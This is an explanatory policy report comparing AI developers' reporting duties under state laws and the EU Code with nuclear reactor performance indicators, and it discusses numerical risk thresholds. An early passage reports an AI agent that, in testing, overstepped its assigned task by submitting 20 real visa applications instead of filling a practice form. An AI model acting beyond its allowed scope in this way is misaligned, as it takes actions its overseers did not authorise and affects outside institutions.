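# Key risk indicators that frontier AI developers could report to a regulator

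## What a risk indicator is and what AI developers already report

A risk indicator is a number that an organization collects at regular intervals because it tends to change with a danger that nobody can observe directly. US nuclear plant operators send a short set of these numbers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter. The companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety documents and file summaries with state offices, and they will file more from 2027. The laws that require those filings don't list figures that every company must calculate in the same way. Which numbers about an AI developer would let a regulator detect rising danger early enough to act?

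Much of the vocabulary comes from three US state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties below apply only to large developers. California uses the same two thresholds (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and so does Illinois.

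The New York and Illinois statutes define *deploying* a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, except when the developer gives an outsider access mainly to evaluate it. Public deployment therefore means that customers can use the model. Internal deployment, which the statutes call "internal use", means that the developer's own staff and automated systems work with the model, possibly before anyone outside has seen it. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a deployed model from helping with serious harm. Examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring accounts.

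An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task of many steps without instructions for each one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an agent that Anthropic was testing. Anthropic had told it to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

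This report refers throughout to two kinds of document. A *system card* (or model card) is the report a developer publishes alongside a model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. A *frontier safety framework* is the company's standing policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model has them. The state laws call it a "frontier AI framework".

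### How an indicator works

A city bus company's crash count is a *lagging* indicator, because it rises only after people have been hurt. The share of buses that fail a monthly brake check is a *leading* indicator, because it can rise weeks before a crash, while there is still time to repair the fleet. If 12 of 400 inspected buses fail, the numerator is 12, the denominator is 400 and the failure rate is 3%. The denominator matters as much as the numerator. Six crashes in two million kilometers is a worse record than six crashes in ten million. A company that sends only its newest buses to the brake check will also report a lower failure rate, even if its brakes are no better than before.

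Brake failures measure how well a protection works, so they are a *key control indicator* (KCI). The share of journeys on icy roads measures exposure to the hazard itself and is a *key risk indicator* (KRI). Either can have a *response threshold*, a value set in advance that triggers a stated action. For example, the city might inspect the whole fleet if brake failures exceed 5%. For an AI developer, a model's score on a test of hacking skill would be a KRI, and the share of harmful requests that its safeguards stop would be a KCI.

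The count for the visa episode depends on the counting rule. An indicator of harm to outsiders might record nothing, since the department processed no application and reported no compromise of its systems. An indicator of actions outside an agent's assigned scope would record 20, or 1 if it counted episodes instead of actions. Neither figure gives a rate without the number of test runs in which the agent could have exceeded its scope. Hoefer argues for recording such near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The same reasoning supports leading indicators generally, but it holds only if firms record near misses consistently.

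### What developers must file on a schedule

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) creates three recurring duties.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned parameters that make up a model) and risks from internal use. The developer sets its own thresholds.

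Developers must also produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day they deploy it. For any frontier developer, the report briefly lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may include all of this in a system card. A developer partly determines when a report is required, because its framework has to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial.

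The third duty comes closest to a quarterly return. Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The section does not set a method for the assessment or a minimum number of assessments, so the length and substance of the summary depend on what the company chose to examine in that period.

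New York's law, in force from January 1, 2027, copies most of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states. That is nearly right, but New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The rules for internal-use summaries differ more in practice. A developer in New York can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state office agrees, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. The receiving office, DIGIT, is part of that department. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that DIGIT opened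 its filing portal on November 10, 2026. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement there and renew it every two years, but its listed contents are only names, addresses, owners and contact persons.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require an outside audit. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the quarterly internal-use summary, which suggests that this requirement applies from January 1, 2027.

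The Illinois audit is annual, and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. But the statute asks the auditor to determine only whether the company complied with the section, which includes following its own framework. The audit report must contain seven items, including a description of any material deviation and an assessment of internal controls, but none is a measurement of risk. A company whose framework sets no numerical limit could pass the audit even if its safeguards weakened that year.

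In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before a covered model goes on the market, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards, which it then keeps up to date. The Code comes closer than the state laws to requiring numbers. Under Measure 4.1, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), signatories define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory chooses what to measure and where each tier begins.

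| Filing | Recipient | Frequency | Content | Standardized risk figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The firm's own thresholds, safeguards, security and governance | No |
| Transparency report (all three states) | Public | Each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts; large firms add summaries of risk assessments | No; Illinois requires machine-readable summaries |
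| Internal-use summary, California | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule of the firm's choice | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | No |
| Internal-use summary, New York and Illinois | DIGIT; Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | As in California | No |
| Disclosure statement, New York and Illinois | Same offices | Every two years; every year | Identity, addresses, owners, contacts | No |
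| Independent audit, Illinois | Public, emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance, deviations, internal controls | No |
| Model Report, EU Code | AI Office | Before release, with updates | Risks and safeguards of the model | No; each signatory sets measurable tiers |

The table omits reports of serious incidents because they are due after an event rather than on a set date. The state laws also include whistleblower rules and limits on disclosure.

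### Prose that each firm structures for itself

The statutes use exact numbers to define who and what the law covers: 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, and, for a risk to count as catastrophic, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They don't require developers to measure and report any of these numbers.

The regulator instead receives documents with common headings and different contents. Suppose one company's summary describes its monitoring of internal agents as "effective" in the spring and "largely effective" in the summer, while another reports that its monitor caught 94% of planted violations and then 91%. An official could ask the second company why its rate fell, provided the test had stayed the same. The first company's change in wording would give the official little to ask about, and there would be no way to rank the two companies.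 Illinois's demand for machine-readable summaries would make such texts easier to search, but it would not determine what each company counts.

The contents of published frameworks can differ widely. METR found twelve frameworks in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. Most did not rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks; xAI's and Magic's were the exceptions. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" level depended on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considered actors with low to medium resources and compared the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's policy at the time referred to people with a basic technical background and named no baseline year in its definition. The three companies' thresholds address a similar danger but define it differently, so a regulator who added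 up the models that had crossed them would be combining results that aren't comparable.

There is a serious case for leaving it this way. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while regulating too late leaves the public exposed. SB 53's answer is to have companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed the frameworks should be as a question that is still open. Microsoft similarly said it valued the qualitative thresholds in its framework for their flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing.

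That argument is strong against fixing a safe level in law, but weaker against asking for a few figures with a common definition. According to Carnegie, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy, and that evidence is less useful if nobody can compare it across companies or quarters. Companies also have a reason not to volunteer hard numbers. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A promise that a filter will stop 99% of a defined set of attacks is easier to enforce than a promise of robust protection, so a cautious lawyer would probably prefer to promise robust protection.

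In the RAISE Act's findings, New York's legislature notes that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The act's duties standardize the subjects developers must cover, but not the measurements. However, the act also allows DIGIT to adopt rules and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. Its examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and the transmission of frameworks to the office, and the list is expressly open-ended. DIGIT could plausibly use this clause to require a quarterly set of numbers without a new statute, although a developer might argue that a power to "consider" such requirements is not a power to impose them.

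## How reactor performance indicators work and how well they have warned

New York would have a precedent for asking a hazardous industry to report a set of numbers each quarter. The NRC has collected such numbers from US power reactors since April 2000 under its Reactor Oversight Process. Operators calculate each number by a fixed rule. Thresholds determine the number's color, and the colors help the NRC decide how closely to inspect the plant. After 25 years, the record is long enough to examine whether the numbers gave warning.

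Until 2000 the NRC graded plants through its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), where a licensee is a company licensed to run a reactor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized SALP in 1997 and 1998. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) recounts that the NRC issued an overall assessment every 12 to 24 months, and that its senior managers met to draw up a "watch list" of plants that needed more attention. The NRC's regions applied the ratings inconsistently, and no clear response followed when they found a problem. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that SALP covered four to seven broad areas over such a long period that an assessor could find examples to support almost any prior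 opinion of a plant, and the owner could reply that the examples were nearly two years old.

The replacement divides plant safety and security into seven areas, called cornerstones, which the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) groups under three headings. Four cornerstones concern the reactor:

- initiating events, the upsets that challenge a plant's safety systems;
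- mitigating systems, the equipment that responds to an upset;
- barrier integrity, meaning the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment that hold radioactive material in;
- emergency preparedness.

Two more concern radiation safety, one for workers and one for the public. The seventh concerns physical protection against sabotage, and the NRC withholds the indicator results for this area from the public.

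The indicators supply only part of the evidence. NRC inspectors also work at every plant, and in fiscal year 2005 they averaged 77 hours of inspection a week per plant, according to GAO. They assign a color to each deficiency they find. A Green inspection finding is a real deficiency of very low risk that the operator must correct, whereas a Green indicator means only that a number lies within its acceptable range.

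### From a scram count to a closer inspection

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, for example by inserting the control rods that stop the chain reaction. Frequent scrams suggest that something keeps upsetting the plant, and each one tests the equipment that has to cool the fuel afterwards. The counting rule comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the industry's trade association developed with NRC staff:

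value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours critical in the last four quarters

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. Operating at 80% of capacity for a year gives about 7,000 critical hours. A value above 3 scrams per 7,000 critical hours is White, above 6 is Yellow and above 25 is Red. Four scrams in 7,500 critical hours give 4 × 7,000 ÷ 7,500 = 3.7, which is White. Three would give 2.8, which is Green. A reactor would need seven scrams in the same number of hours to reach Yellow and 27 to reach Red.

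The formula can mislead when a reactor has run for few hours. A reactor that ran for only 1,000 hours and scrammed once would score 7.0, a Yellow rating. The guideline therefore omits the value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters, although the operator still reports the raw counts.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which scrams count. The rule counts both automatic and manual scrams, a choice that some in the industry disputed. It excludes scrams that are part of a planned test, scrams at 35% power or less that complete a planned shutdown under normal procedures, and shutdowns that operators begin because a tornado or range fire threatens the power lines. A scram during a risky procedure counts even if everyone knew it was likely, unless the operator intended it.

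Such rules do not cover every case. When an operator and the NRC disagree, a joint working group decides, and its answer becomes part of the guideline. Thirteen years after the launch, the industry and the NRC were still settling what to include in a fairly simple count. The 2013 edition of the guideline lists more than two dozen questions from roughly the previous four years. Several concerned a related indicator for "complicated" scrams, which require extra work from the control room. The group decided that a scram at the Wolf Creek plant was complicated and that one at Robinson was not.

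Operators send their data within 21 days of the end of each quarter. The original deadline was 14 days, but the NRC concluded from a six-month pilot that accurate figures took longer. Submission is formally voluntary, although federal accuracy requirements apply to whatever an operator sends. If an operator finds an error that moves an indicator across a threshold, it should correct the record as soon as practical instead of waiting for the next quarter.

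The colors then enter a table called the Action Matrix, which the NRC uses to choose its response. A White result counts toward a plant's level whether it comes from an indicator or an inspector. The version that GAO described in 2006 had five levels:

| Oversight level | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every finding and indicator is Green | Baseline inspections only |
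| Second | One White, or two Whites in different cornerstones | Adds a supplemental inspection of the operator's corrective actions |
| Third | Two or more Whites in one cornerstone, any three Whites, or one Yellow | Adds a broader supplemental inspection |
| Fourth | Two Whites or one Yellow in a cornerstone for five or more quarters, several Yellows, or one Red | Adds the most intensive inspection; the operator commits to an improvement plan |
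| Fifth | Unacceptable margin of safety overall | Orders the operator to modify or suspend operations, or revokes its authority |

At one plant, inspectors issued a White finding because its fire procedures might not have ensured a safe shutdown in a severe fire. One of the plant's indicators was also White at the time. Together, the two results moved the plant from the second level to the third, which brought a more intensive inspection. Either result alone would have brought a lighter response. For 2025, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported 90 of 95 reactors at the first level, five at the second and none above it.

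### Choosing the indicators

An NRC task group selected the original indicators before the launch. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), it looked for measures that met six criteria:

1. People can measure it objectively.
2. It allows a threshold that reflects risk and guides action by the NRC and the operator.
3. It gives a reasonable sample of performance in its area.
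4. It is a valid and verifiable sign of that performance.
5. It encourages appropriate action by the operator and the NRC.
6. It leaves enough time to correct a weakness before the public faces undue risk.

An indicator must be more than measurable to meet all these criteria. A count that operators could improve most easily by not recording events would fail the criterion of encouraging appropriate action, however objective it looked. A count of radiation injuries would be objective and closely related to harm, but it would come too late to prevent those injuries.

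The group applied these ideas when it rejected leakage from the containment building as an indicator, even though plants already measured it. Some operators recorded the leakage as they found it, while others recorded only what remained after repairs, so plants with the same figure could have buildings in different condition. Plants also obtained meaningful data only during outages, and their leakage was usually so far below the legal limit that the indicator would rarely have left Green.

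The group dropped a measure of emergency-preparedness corrective actions completed on time because operators had no common standard for "on time" or for documenting the work. It dropped a count of emergency training because completing training doesn't ensure that anyone performs well. It dropped a count of safety-system activations because, in trials, the count flagged no plant that other indicators had missed. It turned White at only one plant, which the indicator for power changes had already flagged. A threshold one step lower would have flagged five more plants, all of which other indicators had also flagged.

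The task group rejected a measure of the condition of emergency facilities and equipment because plants defined it in different ways, but in January 2025 the NRC introduced a narrower, more precisely defined version. It counts the occasions when a facility or piece of equipment is out of action for more than 168 hours, a necessary emergency function is lost, and the operator has arranged no substitute. The new indicator replaced one for the reliability of warning sirens, which was running out of data as plants moved to a national alert system.

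### Where the thresholds come from

The NRC based the line between Green and White mainly on the industry's past performance. The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied the highest value that each plant had recorded on each indicator, and the NRC chose a rounded figure that about 95% of plants had stayed within. It considered using the average plus two standard deviations, but a few plants with very bad results would have raised that figure and made the test more lenient. For two indicators, unplanned power changes and safety-system failures, it did use the average plus one standard deviation.

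Analysts used risk models to set many of the higher thresholds. These models estimate a plant's core damage frequency, which is how often the fuel would be severely damaged per year of reactor operation. Analysts raised the scram rate in a sample of models to see how the estimate changed. They set the Yellow threshold where core damage frequency rose by 1 in 100,000 a year, and the Red threshold where it rose by 1 in 10,000. The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it took the 1 in 100,000 figure from its guidance on license changes, under which it would not accept a larger permanent increase.

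This method works only where a model connects the indicator to an accident. In some trials, large changes in an indicator barely affected the estimate, so the NRC based some thresholds on limits in the plant's license and set others by professional judgment.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Above 3 | Above 6 | Above 25 | Industry record, then risk models |
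| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | Above 6 | None | None | Industry record |
| Mitigating systems | Emergency power index (added core damage frequency per year) | Above 1 in 1,000,000* | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Risk models |
| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in the coolant, as a share of the license limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | None | Regulatory limit |
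| Worker radiation safety | Lapses in radiation control over four quarters | Above 2 | Above 5 | None | Expert panel, with data from 28 sites |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set doses over four quarters | Above 1 | Above 3 | None | Expert panel, with event reports |

*The index also turns White if a component exceeds its own performance limit.

The same color therefore means different things for different indicators. A Yellow for scrams represents an estimated increase in accident risk, while a Yellow for lapses in radiation control is based on an agreement between NRC and industry experts about how many lapses are too many. The Action Matrix treats the two alike, which makes the response predictable but also makes some colors look more precise than they are.

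Even the modeled thresholds are approximate, because plants have different equipment and the same number of scrams adds more risk at some than at others. The emergency power index, introduced in 2006 with four similar indexes, reduces this problem by estimating the change in risk at each plant, which makes plants easier to compare. But it is more complicated, since it needs a detailed model of the plant and long instructions for calculating the result.

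### How well the indicators matched earlier judgments

Before the launch, the NRC tested the indicators on 17 plants that its senior managers had already rated: three as superior, four as average, four as having declining trends and six as belonging on the watch list. The indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but did less well with those in the middle. Unplanned power changes and safety-system failures matched the managers' ratings most closely. Some of the poorly rated plants had design faults or other problems that no valid indicator covered, and the NRC expected inspectors to find those.

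The NRC tested the new indicators against its own managers' judgments, even though it was replacing SALP partly because critics considered that program's judgments subjective. Agreement showed that the indicators could reproduce much of what managers already believed, at lower cost and with less room for argument, but not that they would find problems the managers had missed. One of the four "average" plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio, where serious corrosion was probably developing around that time.

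A separate trial of the indicator for radioactive releases covered 17 sites, 11 of which the NRC and the industry already regarded as poor performers. The indicator turned White at four of those 11, missing the other seven, and raised no false alarms at the six good performers.

The NRC also asked whether the indicators worsened before managers acted, and before events in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. That program identifies events and equipment problems that could have contributed to a reactor accident, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a backup system. The technical basis does not report how much warning the indicators gave, and refers to a 1999 staff paper for the detailed results.

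The indicator for complicated scrams, added in 2007, appeared to perform better. In a trial on data from 2003 to mid-2006, it flagged every precursor event that involved a scram, wherever there was enough information to tell. But the scram it counted was part of the event itself, so the trial showed that the indicator can be used to identify a serious event when one happens, which is useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The trial provided little evidence about whether the indicator would have changed beforehand.

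### What the numbers showed at Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, during a shutdown for refueling and inspection, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel cap of the reactor vessel. According to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), cracked tubes had leaked cooling water containing boric acid, which had eaten through the six-inch-thick cap. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining and the backup systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted.

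The plant's indicators and inspection findings for that quarter were all Green. Lochbaum writes that these results led the NRC to regard Davis-Besse as the top-performing reactor in the Midwest. At a later U.S. House hearing, a speaker called the Green findings "entirely wrong". The NRC issued a Red finding for the corrosion only after workers had discovered it.

No indicator measured corrosion. The closest one tracked only *identified* leakage from the coolant system, as a percentage of the license limit. The operator, FirstEnergy, had not correctly identified where the boric acid was coming from, so the reported figure may never have included that leak. Even if it had, the indicator would have turned White only if the reported leakage reached half the license limit. An NRC task force later recommended improving the leakage indicator, among more than 50 other changes.

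The plant had other warning signs. Boric acid had collected on the vessel cap and clogged air monitors, and NRC inspectors at the site knew of both problems but did not recognize what they meant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers had to clean the containment air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. FirstEnergy acknowledged that its staff had noticed the individual signs but had not recognized what they meant together. The task force similarly concluded that the NRC had failed to bring available information together when it assessed the plant, according to the summary in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

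A quarterly count of cooler cleanings at Davis-Besse would have jumped in 1999, but beforehand nobody choosing a short national list of indicators had much reason to include it. A fixed set of indicators can detect worsening in what its designers thought to count. Detecting an unfamiliar failure requires somebody to notice that several odd facts are connected, and at Davis-Besse the people with access to those facts did not make the connection.

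The good ratings also weakened oversight. GAO found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions about it because it saw FirstEnergy as a good performer. A false Green can therefore be worse than a missing number if the regulator uses it to decide which plants to inspect less.

The indicators do not deserve all the blame. The corrosion developed over several years, partly under the old ratings, and the NRC had assessed the operator favorably throughout. The Reactor Oversight Process had been running for less than two years when workers found the cavity. Its technical basis also accepts that a few serious events may occur with "little or no advanced indication" of declining performance. Still, Davis-Besse shows that a plant can be unsafe even when all its indicators are Green.

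GAO recommended that the NRC develop better ways to identify deteriorating safety early. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft was unbalanced and rejected two recommendations, including that one. But later in 2004 the Commission told its staff to give more attention to safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that determine whether people act on safety problems. That year it also confirmed safety-culture problems at the Salem and Hope Creek site in New Jersey. It concluded that the Reactor Oversight Process lacked adequate tools to monitor them, and it departed from the Action Matrix to increase its oversight. The NRC issued new inspection guidance in July 2006. Some operators objected that this would bring subjective judgment back into a system that the NRC had designed to reduce it.

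### Why so few indicators left Green

Between 2001 and 2005 operators submitted more than 30,000 indicator reports. GAO found that only 156, about 0.5%, were outside Green, and none was Yellow or Red. Four of the 15 indicators it examined had always been Green at every plant. The NRC had expected about 5% of plants to cross the White threshold on each indicator, so GAO treated the low figure as a reason to doubt that the indicators were identifying weak plants early.

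A low share of White reports does not by itself show that the thresholds were too loose. The NRC set its 95% line using each plant's highest recorded value, whereas the 0.5% is a share of quarterly reports. A plant that briefly crosses a threshold once in five years counts fully toward the first measure but very little toward the second. If each of 15 indicators independently caught 5% of plants at some point in the period, about 46% of plants would have a clean record. GAO counted 46 of 103 plants, or 45%, that had never left Green. The close match is partly luck, because some thresholds came from other methods and failures at a plant are not independent.

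The same review contains stronger evidence of the indicators' weaknesses. One plant always reported Green for its emergency warning system, although NRC inspectors noted that the system did not always work. The inspectors checked indicator data only once a year, so a dispute about a figure could go unnoticed for months. In those five years, inspectors issued seven Yellow and five Red findings, the most serious ratings, while the indicators produced none.

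Plant managers told GAO that they "manage to" the thresholds and often act well before an indicator crosses one. A long run of Green ratings can mean that managers repaired equipment such as pumps early, as the indicator is meant to encourage, or that they hid a problem by arranging the records so that an event didn't count. Somebody outside the company has to check the records and the equipment to find out which.

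A weakness of inspection is that its results depend much more on individual judgment than scram counts do. Inspectors must decide whether a problem is serious enough to document, and the number of Green findings once differed markedly among the NRC's regions. The NRC says the gap peaked in 2013 and narrowed after it gave inspectors new guidance and training, though its staff still considered the screening questions open to interpretation. Indicators made it easier to compare plants, but inspections found more of the important problems at individual plants, and nothing in the record suggests that either could replace the other.

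### What improved after 2000, and what caused it

The NRC reviewed the whole record in its February 2026 staff paper, SECY-26-0014. Accident precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, there have been roughly half as many scrams a year as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. From 2015, the annual average was about 70% lower than in 2000–2014 for inspection findings above Green and 86% lower for indicators above Green. Thirteen reactors closed during the period, but the NRC says the trends are essentially the same per operating reactor.

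Safety very probably improved. The most persuasive of these measures is the fall in precursor events, because the NRC identifies them outside the indicator program and has kept its criteria fairly consistent. Precursors would not necessarily have fallen if operators had only learned to keep their indicators Green.

Most of the 86% fall in White indicators could be the same improvement that the scram count already shows, magnified by a high threshold. Suppose that scrams occur at random and that a reactor averages one a year. About 1.9% of reactors would then have four or more in a given year, which is roughly the number that turns the indicator White. If the average fell to one every two years, only about 0.2% would. Halving the number of scrams would therefore cut the White results by about 90%.

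This also means that a threshold based on past performance becomes less useful as the industry improves. The NRC has not changed its scram thresholds since the launch, so very few plants now cross a line meant to identify unusually poor ones. In 2015–2024 every indicator result above Green involved an upset in plant operation, so the indicators for radiation safety and emergency preparedness, among others, stayed Green at every plant for ten years. These results may reflect excellent performance, but the NRC learned little from them about which plants were weaker.

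These trends don't show how much of the improvement the indicators caused. The NRC moved every plant to the new system in April 2000, after a pilot at a few sites, so there was no comparison group. It changed the inspections at the same time. By 2006 it was also attributing better performance to more than 25 years of operating experience, most of which came before the indicators. The 2026 paper credits modifications that made plants less vulnerable, fewer components whose failure alone could cause a shutdown, better maintenance and additional backup equipment. The managers' remarks to GAO suggest that the indicators may have encouraged some of that work. There is some evidence that the indicators contributed to the improvement, by an unknown amount, and much stronger evidence that they recorded it.

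### Fewer inspections after 2026

The NRC began its latest review after the 2024 ADVANCE Act called for more efficient oversight and a May 2025 executive order directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff started with the indicators. They planned to develop a new set with wider coverage and then remove inspections that the new indicators made unnecessary, but they soon dropped the rewrite. Industry representatives said that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed, and the staff concluded that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits. They decided instead to review indicators case by case from January 2026, and turned to the inspections.

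The Commission approved the inspection changes on March 25, 2026. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, they cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two pressurized-water reactors had required 2,012 hours a year, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. The agency argues that performance improved greatly while inspection hours fell by only 7% between 2000 and 2025, and that some inspections used many hours and found very little.

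That is a reasonable case for moving effort away from unproductive inspections, but two of the changes affect areas where the earlier record showed weaknesses. The staff proposed to eliminate the separate procedure for verifying indicator data and move its important parts into other inspections, because it had produced few violations and very few changes of color. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the process that damaged Davis-Besse. Few recent findings may mean that the danger has receded or that regular checks have kept operators careful, and the NRC cannot determine which from the number of findings alone.

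In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission ordered a later assessment of the combined effects and allowed the staff to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. Inspection findings will be poor evidence for that assessment, because fewer inspection hours tend to produce fewer findings whatever condition the plants are in. The number of Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Scrams and precursor events depend less on inspection hours, but both usually occur after trouble has begun.

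## The case for routine numerical indicators

The NRC could base some of its thresholds on risk models because engineers had spent decades working out how a reactor core might melt. Advocates of numerical indicators for AI want developers to start linking thresholds to risk models now. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a company could do this. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which also grades developers' safety policies.

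One criticism of existing policies is that no company states how much risk it will accept. A company can name the capabilities it considers dangerous without setting a limit on risk. Risk can then keep rising with each model while the protections become less adequate.

### From an accepted risk to a required protection

The method starts with a *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability of a given loss over a given time, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If nobody can sensibly put a price on the harm, the developer can instead set a probability for a specific event. One of the paper's examples is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

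Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this figure, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI has no such limit, so Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own limit for now, after consulting the public.

The next step is a risk model, which divides the route to a harm into stages and estimates how likely each is. One stage might be a criminal group using an AI model to find flaws in software. The estimates could come from a Delphi survey, a structured way of collecting expert judgments. Experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised the group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become a test, and the score is a KRI linked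 to real-world risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score.

Each KRI threshold has a matching KCI threshold, which is the minimum protection the developer needs once a model crosses the KRI threshold. A developer that cannot reach this minimum must pause development until it can.

The paper gives an example of such a pair, which it calls fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain security level 3 on a scale from the research organization RAND, which ranks protections by the capability of the thieves they should stop. The aim is to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage under 1% a year. (The paper prints "below $500M", evidently a slip.) According to a footnote, establishing such links between capability and risk "remains challenging" with current methods.

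Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. For illustration, suppose that theft of the model is the only route to the damage, and that a stolen model scoring 60% would have a 20% chance of leading to it. To stay within a tolerance of 1% a year, the developer must keep the yearly chance of theft at or below 5%, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If its next model scores 80% and the chance of damage after a theft doubles to 40%, the limit on the yearly chance of theft falls to 2.5%.

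Now suppose the company's security cannot reduce the chance of theft below 4%. The company can hold back the stronger model or go ahead and accept a risk of 1.6% a year. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, because few protections exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. They also argue that a company that goes ahead has chosen a risk tolerance, whether or not it publishes one.

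The paper divides KCIs into three kinds. Containment KCIs concern theft of the model or access to it, and can use a security level where no continuous measure exists. Deployment KCIs concern misuse and accidents while the model is in use, such as the number of customer interactions per month in which somebody *jailbreaks* the model, or gets past its safeguards. Assurance KCIs would provide positive evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm. The paper's example is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer, though it notes that in early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

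### What a number adds to a description

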